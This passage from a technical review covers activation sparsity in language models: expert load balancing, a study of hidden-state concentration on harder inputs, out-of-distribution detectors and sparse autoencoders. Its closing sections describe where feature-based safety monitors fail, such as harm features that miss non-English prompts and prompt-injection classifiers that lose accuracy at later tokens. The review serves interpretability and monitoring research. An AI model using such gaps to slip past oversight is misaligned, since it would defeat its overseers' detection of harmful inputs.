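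Peng and colleagues found past loads to be a more reliable basis for planning. When they replayed a fixed mix of workloads on eight simulated GPUs, the relative load was 1.44 without copies of experts, 1.06–1.07 with a plan based on past or whole-trace loads, and 1.006 with a new plan for every layer and batch, so most of the imbalance was persistent. Wei and colleagues used 64 GPUs with only two experts each, so a single busy expert had a larger effect, and their traffic changed more. A plan based on past loads should therefore do worst just after the kind of text changes, when the load shifts most.

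On real hardware, Peng and colleagues' system processed GSM8K prompts 17.4% faster and agentic prompts 7.2% faster. According to Wei and colleagues, balancing matters less while a model generates its answer, because fetching weights from memory then takes most of the time.

Copying experts balances the load across GPUs and leaves the model's activations unchanged. The copies are identical and the weights $g_i$ stay the same, so each token still passes through the experts that the router selected, only on a different GPU. When Peng and colleagues ran a layer with and without copies, the outputs matched bit for bit.

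In the example with eight experts, copies of A, B and C on the less busy GPUs could bring every GPU to 25 selections. An operator who monitored only the GPUs would then see the same even load on familiar and unfamiliar text, even though expert A's share of the tokens rose from 25% to 75% on the unfamiliar text. To detect the shift, the operator would have to log the router's selections before the software distributes them among the copies.

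## The last hidden state becomes sparser on harder inputs

In the models described so far, an activation function, a threshold or a router determines which units stay at zero. No such mechanism acts on the last hidden state, from which a model predicts the next token, so its sparsity refers to how much of its magnitude is concentrated in a few units rather than how many units are zero. Nothing in the architecture keeps this concentration constant, and in the most direct study of the question, it rises as inputs get harder.

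Jin and colleagues released the study in March 2026 and revised it in September. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted it for 2026. In the March version, they described the difference between inputs as a degree of distribution shift. In the revision, they call it difficulty and add that the effect may not appear in single samples, although the title still refers to a shift.

The experiments used open-weight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and measured the last hidden state at the end of the prompt. The prompts asked for an answer without written reasoning. The effect was noticeably less stable with written reasoning, so the results may not apply to assistants that reason at length before they answer.

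### Four ways to make an input harder

The first test used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five difficulty levels, from basic arithmetic to competition problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last hidden state became sparser as difficulty increased. Top-10% Energy, effective rank and Hoyer sparsity each had an absolute correlation with difficulty above 0.89.

Jin and colleagues then drew 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which rates difficulty on a scale from about 1 to 10. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report p-values below $10^{-117}$. A p-value that small mostly reflects the size of the sample. With 10,000 problems, even a correlation of 0.02 would pass the usual significance test, while $10^{-117}$ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. For two smaller models they list the correlations themselves:

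| Model and layer | Top-5% Energy | Top-10% Energy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.129 | 0.130 | −0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 | 0.271 | −0.135 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.072 | −0.089 | 0.052 |

A correlation of 0.129 means that difficulty accounts for under 2% of the variation in concentration between problems, and 0.271 means about 7%.

These values probably differ from the 0.89 on MATH-500 because the two tests correlate different things. The MATH-500 figure seems to be calculated from the averages of the five levels, and averaging removes most of the noise. If single problems had a correlation of 0.2 and each level had 100 problems, the level averages would have a correlation of about 0.9, so both results are compatible with one weak effect. Jin and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.915 between Top-10% Energy and accuracy on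 MATH-500. This too describes how levels differ, and doesn't show that concentration can identify the problems a model will get wrong.

For the second kind of difficulty, they took ten-option multiple-choice questions from 14 academic fields and added five or ten wrong options to each. They made the new options by altering existing ones, for example by flipping a sign or changing a unit. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last hidden state became more concentrated with each addition in nearly every field, on all four measures. Four other models showed the same pattern.

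The third test placed a statement in the prompt that was either true or contradicted what the model had learned. In one pair, the true statement was that an equation shows the equality of two expressions, and the false version changed "two" to "nine". False statements made the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B more concentrated. Jin and colleagues list increases of 0.0378, 0.0114 and 0.0102, probably for Top-5% Energy, Top-10% Energy and Hoyer sparsity, with all p-values below $2 \times 10^{-29}$. False statements had the same effect in three models with 32 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The comparison controls well for length because the two versions of a statement differ by only a word or two.

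Finally, they embedded reasoning questions in background text of about 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Longer contexts made the vectors in the final layers more concentrated but changed the intermediate layers little. This is consistent with the DeepMath results, where the correlation at layer 8 is close to zero and has the opposite sign.

The difference between layers limits how far the study applies to the methods in earlier sections. ReLU, TEAL's thresholds and Gemma 3n's moving cut-off create zeros inside the network, mostly in layers where Jin and colleagues found little change in concentration. That stability is mildly reassuring, but the measure ignores overall scale, and a change in scale can alter how many activations a frozen threshold sets to zero. The measure also describes the vector passed between blocks, whereas the zeros that save computation are mostly in the feed-forward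 layers.

### A toy model trained from scratch

To find out where the effect comes from, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial world of facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, and rules derive new facts from old ones:

$$r_3(x,z) \Leftarrow r_1(x,y) \wedge r_2(y,z).$$

If $r_1$ were "is the parent of" and $r_2$ were "is married to", $r_3$ would be "is the parent-in-law of". The model had to predict the second entity from the first entity and the relation. The test items were facts from the training data (memorised), derivable facts that the main text calls in-distribution, and harder derivable facts that it calls out-of-distribution. The table gives Top-5% Energy for each group, in per cent.

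| Parameters | Training steps | Memorised | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion | 2,500 | 26.11 | 26.03 | 26.26 |
| 0.04 billion | 2,000 | 25.96 | 25.94 | 26.06 |
| 0.17 billion | 2,500 | 27.64 | 27.58 | 27.76 |
| 1.34 billion | 1,500 | 30.28 | 30.54 | 30.84 |
| 1.34 billion | 2,000 | 30.00 | 30.23 | 30.55 |
| 1.34 billion | 2,500 | 29.60 | 29.75 | 30.11 |

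Only the largest model's Top-5% Energy rises steadily from left to right. At 2,500 steps, its accuracy fell from 81% to 63% to 38% across the three groups, while its Top-5% Energy rose by half a point. In the smaller models, the hardest items also had the highest values, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the in-distribution items were slightly less concentrated than the memorised ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern emerges from training if the model has enough capacity, since nothing in the training objective rewarded it.

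However, the groups differ in rule length as well as familiarity. According to the appendix, the hard facts follow from rules of one or two steps and the in-distribution facts from rules of three or more. Short rules are harder in this world because they are easy to satisfy, so a question often has several correct answers. A model that has learned the rule perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three correct answers will match the expected one only about a third of the time. The extra concentration could come from representing several possible answers at once. The appendix also labels both groups of derived facts out-of-distribution, so the paper is inconsistent about which facts count as unfamiliar.

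### Concentration first rises and then falls during training

In a longer run of the largest model, Jin and colleagues measured concentration on a fixed set of training examples every 200 steps. Top-5% Energy rose from about 27.5% to nearly 32% by step 1,300, while accuracy climbed from about 10% to over 60%. Top-5% Energy then fell to about 27.8% by step 5,000, with accuracy steady at around 75%.

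They interpret the rise in sparsity as feature selection, in which the model amplifies the few coordinates that help with the task, and the fall as consolidation, in which it spreads what it has learned over many coordinates. On this account, the model completes the second phase for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones, so a dense last hidden state is a sign that it has learned a pattern well.

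The end point fits this description less well than it seems to, because the trained model's vectors are no denser than random ones or than its own vectors before training. A vector of random draws from a normal distribution has 27.9% of its energy in its top 5% of entries. Top-5% Energy therefore can't distinguish a rich representation from an unstructured one.

If familiar inputs consolidate while unfamiliar ones lag behind, the gap between them should widen once concentration starts to fall. In the table above, Top-5% Energy fell between steps 1,500 and 2,500 by 0.68 points on memorised facts, 0.79 on in-distribution facts and 0.73 on out-of-distribution facts. The gap between memorised and out-of-distribution facts narrowed from 0.56 to 0.51 points. Unfamiliar facts became denser at least as quickly as memorised ones, which is evidence against this account. But the window is short, and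 the gap might have widened later in training.

### What the proof covers

Jin and colleagues support the two phases with a theorem about a simplified model. Let $h_i$ be the last hidden state for training example $i$ of $n$. During training it changes according to

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} K_{ik}\,g_k \;-\; \lambda h_i \;+\; r_i.$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient for example $k$, the direction in which changing its vector would most increase its error. $K_{ik}$ measures how strongly learning from example $k$ moves the vector of example $i$. The term $\lambda h_i$ comes from weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step, and $r_i$ is everything else.

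The theorem describes how the average absolute value of the last hidden state's entries changes during training. Early in training, the matrix that turns this vector into predictions is close to zero, so the gradients passing through it are weak and weight decay dominates. The average falls as long as it is above a certain level.

The theorem guarantees that the average later rises throughout a stretch of training if four conditions hold. A fixed share of the examples must still be hard, the gradients must push the entries of those examples away from zero, learning from other examples must interfere only weakly, and the average must start low enough. Jin and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees the fall and the rise separately and doesn't predict the full sequence on its own.

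The larger problem is that the average absolute value depends on scale. Weight decay alone would give $h_i(t) = h_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$, which shrinks every entry by the same factor. The first phase of the theorem can therefore occur without any change in concentration, but the experiment found a rise and fall in Top-k Energy. Moreover, weight decay drives the theorem's first phase, but Jin and colleagues trained the toy model without it.

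The second phase doesn't match the familiarity account either. In the proof, the average rises because the vectors of persistently hard examples grow, whereas the account requires mastered examples to become dense while hard ones stay sparse. The theorem also covers only training examples and makes no prediction about inputs the model has never seen, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

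### Hard or unfamiliar?

Hard problems may be familiar from training, while a simple sum written in a rare language may be unfamiliar. The mathematics tests mainly vary difficulty, as do the tests that add answer options or lengthen the context, though these also change the format somewhat.

One smaller experiment comes closer to separating the two. Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked what colour mangoes are on the inside after one of four kinds of context: a related fact about bananas, an irrelevant fact about Canada's capital, a false statement that bananas are green inside, or a random word such as "Promotion". Top-5% Energy was 57.2% after the related fact, 58.2% after the irrelevant one and 59.8% after the false one, but 76.0% after a random word.

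A random word adds little difficulty to the question, while the false statement offers a more tempting wrong answer. Unfamiliarity, or some other property of the odd prompt, therefore explains the jump better than difficulty does. The prompt with the random word is also the shortest of the four, so length could matter, but its effect would have to reverse to explain both this jump and the rise between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens.

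Harder mathematics problems tend to be longer and contain more notation, which could change the final vector regardless of how difficult they are for the model. One check would be to compare problems of equal length but different difficulty. Jin and colleagues controlled one important factor, the last token, in the MATH-500 and DeepMath tests by measuring after a standard chat format that ends with the same token for every problem.

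The experiments had less control over the next token. The model predicts that token from the last hidden state, so anything that changes the start of the reply will change the vector. In the multiple-choice test, going from ten to twenty options doubles the number of letters the model could answer with. The prompt listed for judging contradictory statements asks for "True" or "False". If the third test used this prompt throughout, the correct reply was "False" in every conflicting case and "True" in every other, and the difference in concentration might come from the two words. Asking half the questions in reverse ("Is this statement wrong?") would separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the conflict.

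Jin and colleagues say they focused on reasoning and long-context questions, and leave open whether the pattern holds in multilingual use, creative writing or mixture-of-experts models. Testing a model on questions it can still answer, in a language rare in its training data, would be more informative about distribution shift than testing it on another set of harder problems.

### A few large coordinates could produce the whole effect

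According to the familiarity account, Top-5% Energy rises on unfamiliar inputs because they draw on fewer dimensions. But it would also rise if one coordinate grew and all the others stayed the same. The mango results include both Top-5% and Top-10% Energy, which allows a rough test between these explanations.

Suppose the vector has 1,500 entries, about the width of this model, and all but one follow a normal distribution. For each context, the reported Top-5% Energy then determines how large the remaining entry must be, which in turn gives the expected Top-10% Energy.

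| Context | Reported Top-5% Energy | Size of the one large entry, relative to a typical one | Expected Top-10% Energy | Reported Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 57.2% | 32.1 | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Irrelevant fact | 58.2% | 32.9 | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| False statement | 59.8% | 34.5 | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| Random word | 76.0% | 54.8 | 81.3% | 82.0% |

The expected and reported values differ by less than one percentage point in every row. A distribution with a longer tail throughout would fit much worse. For example, a stretched exponential distribution with 57.2% of its energy in the top 5% has about 73% in the top 10%. Several large entries would fit about as well as one, so the calculation doesn't determine how many there are.

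On this reading, the false statement made one coordinate, or a small group, about 7% larger relative to the rest. The other 1,499 entries need not have changed, and there is no evidence that the model used fewer features. Massive activations like those that disturbed the relative thresholds discussed earlier could have this effect. Anyone with the weights could settle this by removing the few largest coordinates and measuring the concentration of the rest.

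The effective ranks that Jin and colleagues report for this experiment are unreliable because they don't match the paper's own formula. Under that formula, a vector with 57.2% of its energy in 5% of its entries has an effective rank of at most 0.35, but the paper lists 0.67.

Concentration also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the vector (5,0) by 45 degrees gives about (3.5,3.5), which has the same length but splits the energy equally. An engineer could rotate the last hidden state for every input and reverse the rotation in the matrix that follows, which would change Top-k Energy but leave all predictions the same. Easy and hard inputs can still be compared within one model, but "fewer dimensions" describes that model's coordinates, not how much information the vector holds.

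Higher concentration in the last hidden state does not mean that more of its units are inactive, so this kind of sparsity does not help engineers skip computation.

### Why normalisation doesn't remove it

RMSNorm divides every entry of a hidden state by the same number, which leaves Top-k Energy unchanged, so the transformer's repeated normalisation does not correct the change in sparsity.

The learned gains that follow multiply different coordinates by different numbers, but those numbers are the same for every input. For example, if an easy input gives (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) and a hard one gives (8,1,1,1,1,0,0,0), the largest entry holds 80% of the energy in the first and 94% in the second. A gain of one quarter on the first coordinate turns them into (1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) and (2,1,1,1,1,0,0,0), with shares of 20% and 50%. Both shares fall, but the hard input is still more concentrated. Equalizing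 the shares would require a gain that depended on the input and acted on the first coordinate alone.

### Concentration as a warning signal

The DeepMath correlations suggest that the concentration of a single prompt's vector would be a weak signal for an operator trying to detect unfamiliar inputs. If difficulty and Top-5% Energy followed a joint normal distribution, the harder of two randomly chosen problems would have the more concentrated vector 54% of the time in Qwen2.5-3B and 59% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 50% by chance. Averages over many prompts would be more reliable, but a change in prompt format or length could also shift them.

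Detectors for unfamiliar inputs mostly use properties of the activations other than sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. In their experiments, familiar and unfamiliar data activated different sets of features. Their detector computes the cosine similarity between a new input's features and the average features of each known class. If a class normally activates the first two of four features equally, an input that activates only the last two has a similarity of 0, although the number of active features is the same. The detector therefore works even where sparsity is stable. It performed as well as or better than earlier detectors on standard benchmarks.

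Familiar and unfamiliar inputs also differ in how strongly they activate features. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) identifies core features for each class that a classifier knows. Unfamiliar inputs activated the core features of their assigned class more weakly than genuine members did, and they activated hardly any core features of other classes. Top-k Energy ignores scale, so it would miss the difference in strength if all the activations were weaker by the same factor.

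Which activations best reveal an unfamiliar input may depend on how far the input is from the training data. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) splits a classifier's activations into a part that strongly affects its output and a part that hardly does. For inputs far from the training data, the part with little effect worked better for detection, apparently because training on the classification task had left it largely unchanged. For inputs close to the training data, it helped to use only the part that affects the output. Top-k Energy is computed over the whole vector, so it mixes the two parts.

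All three papers study classifiers, so they neither confirm nor contradict the results on language models. They do show that unfamiliar inputs can clearly change activations in ways that a measure of concentration would not detect.

Jin and colleagues propose a different use, choosing the worked examples that precede a question in the prompt. Their method finds examples on similar topics and keeps those whose last hidden states are about as concentrated as the question's, so that examples and question should be about equally hard. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, it scored 76.60%, and Auto-CoT, an existing method that picks examples by clustering, scored 75.20%. The difference is 7 problems out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Topic matching may also account for part of it. MATH problems are labeled by difficulty,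 so a comparison with examples matched by label would show whether concentration adds anything to the labels.

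## Sparse autoencoders on text unlike their training data

Karmacharya and colleagues' detector used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few learned features. The measure of sparsity for an SAE is L0, the number of features active for one token. Unlike sparsity in the earlier cases, L0 depends on the SAE as well as the model, so two SAEs can give a different L0 for the same activations. If L0 rises from 50 on English text to 80 on Finnish, the model may be representing more things at once, or the SAE's thresholds may not suit the new activations.

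### How an SAE rewrites a vector

The input $x$ is one of the model's own vectors, often the hidden state between two blocks. The SAE computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces one pre-activation per feature, and there are usually many times more features than entries in $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the pre-activations to zero. Each nonzero $f_i$ multiplies its feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these weighted directions and a constant. Training reduces the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping L0 low.

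A single coordinate of the hidden state tends to respond to many unrelated things, whereas a feature should ideally stand for one concept. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that the vector at the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If the SAE may use only two features for this token, it has to leave something out or merge several concepts into one feature. If it uses ten thousand, a researcher can't read the whole list, though a list of fifty is manageable. Any claim about what a model represents at a given token therefore depends on the rule that decides which features are active.

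### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The simplest rule, used by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0, the number of active latents, at $k$ on any text, unless fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive, which they found almost never happens at reasonable values of $k$.

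BatchTopK fixes only the average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the largest $n \times k$ pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so a token with more to represent can use more features. One of their SAEs activated a single feature on some tokens and over 80 on others. After training they drop the batch rule, because it makes a token's features depend on whichever other tokens share its batch. In its place they use one threshold for all features,

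$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big],$$

where $z_{ij}(X)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$. The threshold is the smallest activation that survived in a batch, averaged over a number of batches. From then on it is a frozen threshold like those of TEAL and Prox, with those batches as its calibration set.

JumpReLU gives each feature $i$ its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts along with the weights:

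$$\sigma(z)_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use this rule for a public collection of SAEs covering Google's Gemma 3 models. To reach a chosen target $L_0^\star$, they add a penalty to the training objective:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2,$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the L0 for input $x$. The penalty acts only during training, and afterwards all the thresholds are frozen.

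Suppose an SAE has four features, and two tokens have the pre-activations (8,5,3,1) and (6,2,1,1). TopK with $k = 2$ keeps two features for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight numbers (8, 6, 5 and 3), so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. Suppose also that BatchTopK's threshold, averaged over many batches, is 2.8, and that a JumpReLU SAE has learned the thresholds (3.5,4.5,2.5,1.5). The table gives the L0 of each token when all pre-activations are multiplied by a common factor.

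| Pre-activations | TopK | BatchTopK with its frozen threshold | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Doubled | 2 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Halved | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

All three average 2 active features per token on the original numbers. Doubling the numbers leaves TopK's average at 2 and raises the other two averages to 2.5 and 3. Halving the numbers lowers those two averages to 1 and 0.5.

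In a real SAE the effect could be much larger, because active features are so rare. *Gemma Scope 2* includes SAEs with about 65,000 features and a target L0 of 50, or 0.08% of them. If pre-activations followed an exponential distribution, the earlier formula for Prox, $A = A_0^{1/c}$, would apply. Activations 10% larger than in training would then raise L0 from 50 to about 96, and activations 10% smaller would lower it to about 22. Real SAEs are probably less sensitive, since training can place a threshold in a gap between the values that matter and the ones that don't.

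Even on familiar text, a frozen threshold gives an L0 slightly off its target. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 20$ on the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text. The realised L0 was 19.0 on the small model Pythia-160M and 19.7 on Gemma-2-2B, so a drift of half a feature on a new kind of text would mean little.

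### Normalising before encoding

When every component of the hidden state grows by the same factor, the SAE is affected more than the model. RMSNorm cancels the factor before the next block's computation, but an SAE attached to the hidden state receives the enlarged vector. If the number of active SAE features (L0) then rises from 50 to 80, most of the increase is an artefact of the SAE's sensitivity to scale.

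Gao and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean from each vector and scaling it to length 1 before encoding. This cancels any common factor in the hidden state, so L0 stays the same even with a frozen threshold.

McDougall and colleagues instead divide all vectors from a given layer by one fixed number, chosen so that the mean squared length is 1 on the training text. This lets them reuse training settings across layers whose raw activations differ in length by orders of magnitude. After training, they fold the number into the SAE's weights. A vector 30% longer than usual is still 30% longer when it reaches the encoder, so this normalisation does not protect against changes of scale in use.

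When each vector is scaled separately, a massive activation that grows on unfamiliar text can shrink all the other coordinates, as it can with RMSNorm. Features that depend only on those coordinates may then fall below a frozen threshold, though they would have stayed active with a fixed divisor.

If L0 drifts, a researcher can check for a change of scale by rescaling the new vectors to the average length of the training vectors and encoding them again. If L0 returns to its old value, the drift is not evidence that the model is representing more or fewer things. If it doesn't, the vectors have changed direction as well as length, and either the model or the SAE could be the cause.

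### Training with the wrong L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, first released in August 2025 and published at ICML in 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that each SAE has a correct L0, and that training with any other value produces features that mix concepts. This challenges the view that L0 is a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

They tested this on artificial data with known features. In the smallest case there were five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature, A, tended to occur with the other four. An SAE trained with L0 = 2 recovered all five exactly. They then started another SAE from this solution and trained it with L0 = 1.8. Its features for the other four each absorbed some of A. When A instead tended to be absent when the others were present, they absorbed a negative amount of A.

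Training an SAE to minimize reconstruction error causes it to mix concepts in one feature. Suppose concept A occurs alone on half the tokens, giving the vector (1,0), and together with concept B on the other half, giving (1,1), but the SAE can activate only one feature. A pure feature for A has a squared error of 0 on the first kind of token and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. A mixed feature in the direction (0.85,0.53) has errors of 0.28 and 0.10, which average 0.19.

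With 50 true features, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE trained at L0 = 5 had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Anyone comparing the two by reconstruction error at equal L0, as is usual, would therefore prefer the incorrect SAE. Training at L0 = 18, which was too high, also mixed features, but the SAE still learned many of them correctly, whereas at L0 = 5 every feature was affected. SAEs that began training with too high an L0 recovered when it was lowered to 11, while those that began with too low an L0 recovered only partly.

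The true features of a language model are unknown, so the correct L0 has to be estimated indirectly. When an SAE mixes features, its directions share components and become more similar. In the artificial data, the average similarity between directions was lowest at the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and similarity rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few features also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have a lower L0, below 100.

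The evidence that L0 is too low is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 200. On Gemma-2-2B the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. They also suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others, since different features may need different thresholds. That would explain why JumpReLU SAEs performed better than BatchTopK SAEs at a high L0.

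### What a drift in L0 does to the features

Features become mixed during training, when the error signal changes $W_{\text{dec}}$. In use, $W_{\text{dec}}$ is fixed, so a drift in L0 on unfamiliar text does not mix them. If L0 falls from 200 to 100 on Finnish text, each feature still points in the same direction, but the reconstruction gets worse because features that should contribute are missing. Similarly, the artificial SAE with the true features and an L0 of 5 has a large error even though its features are correct.

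An upward drift in the number of active features can also increase the error. Gao and colleagues raised $k$ in SAEs already trained with TopK. A small increase reduced the error, but larger ones raised it substantially because the extra features had not been trained to be active together. Training with two values of $k$ at once largely removed the problem. Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training gave reconstructions as good as TopK's only when the resulting L0 was below the training value.

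*Sparse but Wrong* implies that a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions can get worse on unfamiliar text when the correlations between concepts change, even if L0 doesn't. A feature trained at too low an L0 also contains whatever usually accompanied its concept in the training text. If A always occurs alone in the new text, the mixed feature for A and B described above still adds some of B to the reconstruction. The average error rises from 0.19 to 0.28. The vectors' energy also falls, so the error rises from 13% to 28% of that energy. L0 stays at 1 throughout.

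The correct L0 may depend on the text. A page of legal argument might involve more concepts per token than a list of web links, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their method as a way to find the right L0 for a given training distribution. A higher L0 on harder text could therefore be correct. A TopK SAE cannot raise its L0 on harder text because it uses a fixed count for every token, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal".

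### Same L0, worse reconstruction

L0 is useless as a warning sign in a TopK SAE because TopK selects $k$ features for any input, just as a mixture-of-experts router selects $k$ experts. Suppose an SAE with $k = 1$ has features along the first two coordinates of a three-coordinate vector and none along the third. For the familiar input (5,1,0), it keeps the 5, and the squared error is 1 out of a total squared length of 26, or 4%. For the unfamiliar input (3,1,4), it keeps the 3, and the squared error is 17 out of 26, or 65%. Both vectors have the same length, so normalising them wouldn't remove this difference.

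When the threshold is frozen, a direction missing from the dictionary can raise or lower L0. L0 falls if the new content matches no feature well, because few pre-activations pass the threshold, and rises if the content matches many features slightly. The two effects can also cancel.

Researchers therefore report the quality of the reconstruction alongside L0. One measure is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to explain. Another is the added loss: they replace the model's vector with $\hat{x}$, let the model continue, and record how much its prediction error increases. A third measure, loss recovered, compares that increase with the damage from replacing the vector with zeros:

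$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the hidden state does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstruction in place of the hidden state, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. An SAE could therefore recover 98% of the loss on both familiar and unfamiliar text and still perform considerably worse on one than the other.

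### From base models to chat models

The best-studied shift for SAEs is from a base model, trained only to predict text, to the chat model that developers make by training it further. When an SAE trained on the base model's activations is applied to the chat model, the weights are different and the text often is too.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) changes the model while keeping the text the same. On 409,000 tokens of web text, an SAE trained on the base model, Gemma-2-2B, increased that model's loss by 0.863 and the chat version's loss by 0.886, a difference of less than 3%. The difference might have been larger on conversations.

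*Llama Scope* (2024) also reports L0. Its base-model SAEs showed no significant rise in L0 or added loss on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, except at the last layer. A strict TopK rule would keep L0 constant, so the L0 result is informative only if the SAEs use a threshold after training. At layer 15, the added loss was 0.162 in the base model but only 0.090 in the chat model, at the same L0. *Llama Scope* cautions that this doesn't make the SAE a better fit for the chat model, since the tasks used to test that model may be less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

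*DLM-Scope* (2026) found a similar last-layer exception in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. It trained SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions and inserted each set into the instruction-tuned one. The two sets performed similarly except at the deepest layer tested, where their effects on the loss diverged. Jin and colleagues likewise found the clearest changes in concentration in the final layers. Instruction tuning is meant to change the model's output, and the final layers are closest to that output, so it is plausible that SAEs become outdated there first.

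An average loss can also hide the failure of one important feature. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a base SAE with a chat SAE on a Gemma chat model. The two SAEs had similar effects on the loss, both on ordinary text and on the model's own replies to instructions. But the chat SAE better reconstructed the refusal direction, the direction in the activations associated with declining a request. The cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction was 0.98 for the chat SAE and 0.86 for the base SAE. Squaring these values shows that the base SAE missed about 26% of the direction's energy and the chat SAE about 4%. Refusals affect few tokens in ordinary text, so an error in the refusal direction hardly changes the average loss, even though it may matter a lot to a safety researcher.

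### Other languages and later positions

A change of language is the shift most likely to matter, because many SAEs are trained mostly on English text. When Google tested its earlier SAEs for Gemma 2 on different parts of the Pile, the added loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a collection of European parliamentary proceedings in many languages.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tested its SAEs on held-out text from their training mix and on WikiText-103, a set of English Wikipedia articles outside that mix. The loss recovered was high on both. This is only partly reassuring, because encyclopaedia articles are a mild shift and loss recovered is a lenient measure.

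Its main experiments concern which features are active. For each of eight languages, the researchers selected the five features that carried the most information about whether a prompt was harmful, in chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They then compared the languages' sets using the overlap ratio from the first section. In the late layers, the overlap between English and any other language was at most 0.03 in Llama, 0.13 in Qwen and 0.04 in Gemma. Other pairs overlapped far more. Arabic and Russian, for example, had an overlap of 0.52 in Qwen.

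A monitor that tracks five English harm features could therefore miss harmful prompts in Hindi even if L0 were identical in both languages. The overlap measure is strict, however, because it compares only five features per language, so a feature that ranks fifth in one language and sixth in another does not count as shared. Comparing the features' directions gives a less extreme result. Similarities between English and the other languages reached up to 0.25 in Qwen, though English was still the most isolated language in all three models.

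SAEs can also be applied to tokens much later in a text than any they were trained on. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on sequences of 64 tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues on sequences of at most 128, while a conversation with an assistant can run to many thousands.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik tested how accurate a classifier built on SAE features stays as the text continues. They used records of an AI agent handling banking, travel and office tasks, in which some emails or web pages contained a prompt injection, an instruction planted by an attacker. They kept only failed attacks, so that the classifier couldn't rely on the agent's harmful actions. They ran the records through Gemma-2-2B, trained the classifier at the last token of the suspicious passage, and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. With standard SAE features, the classifier worked well at the passage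 itself, but its accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens.

This failure need not involve any drift in L0 or in reconstruction. A standard SAE encodes each token separately, so the features for a token far from the injection may describe that token accurately and have nothing to do with the attack. The researchers' own SAE gives every feature $j$ a running state,

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)},$$

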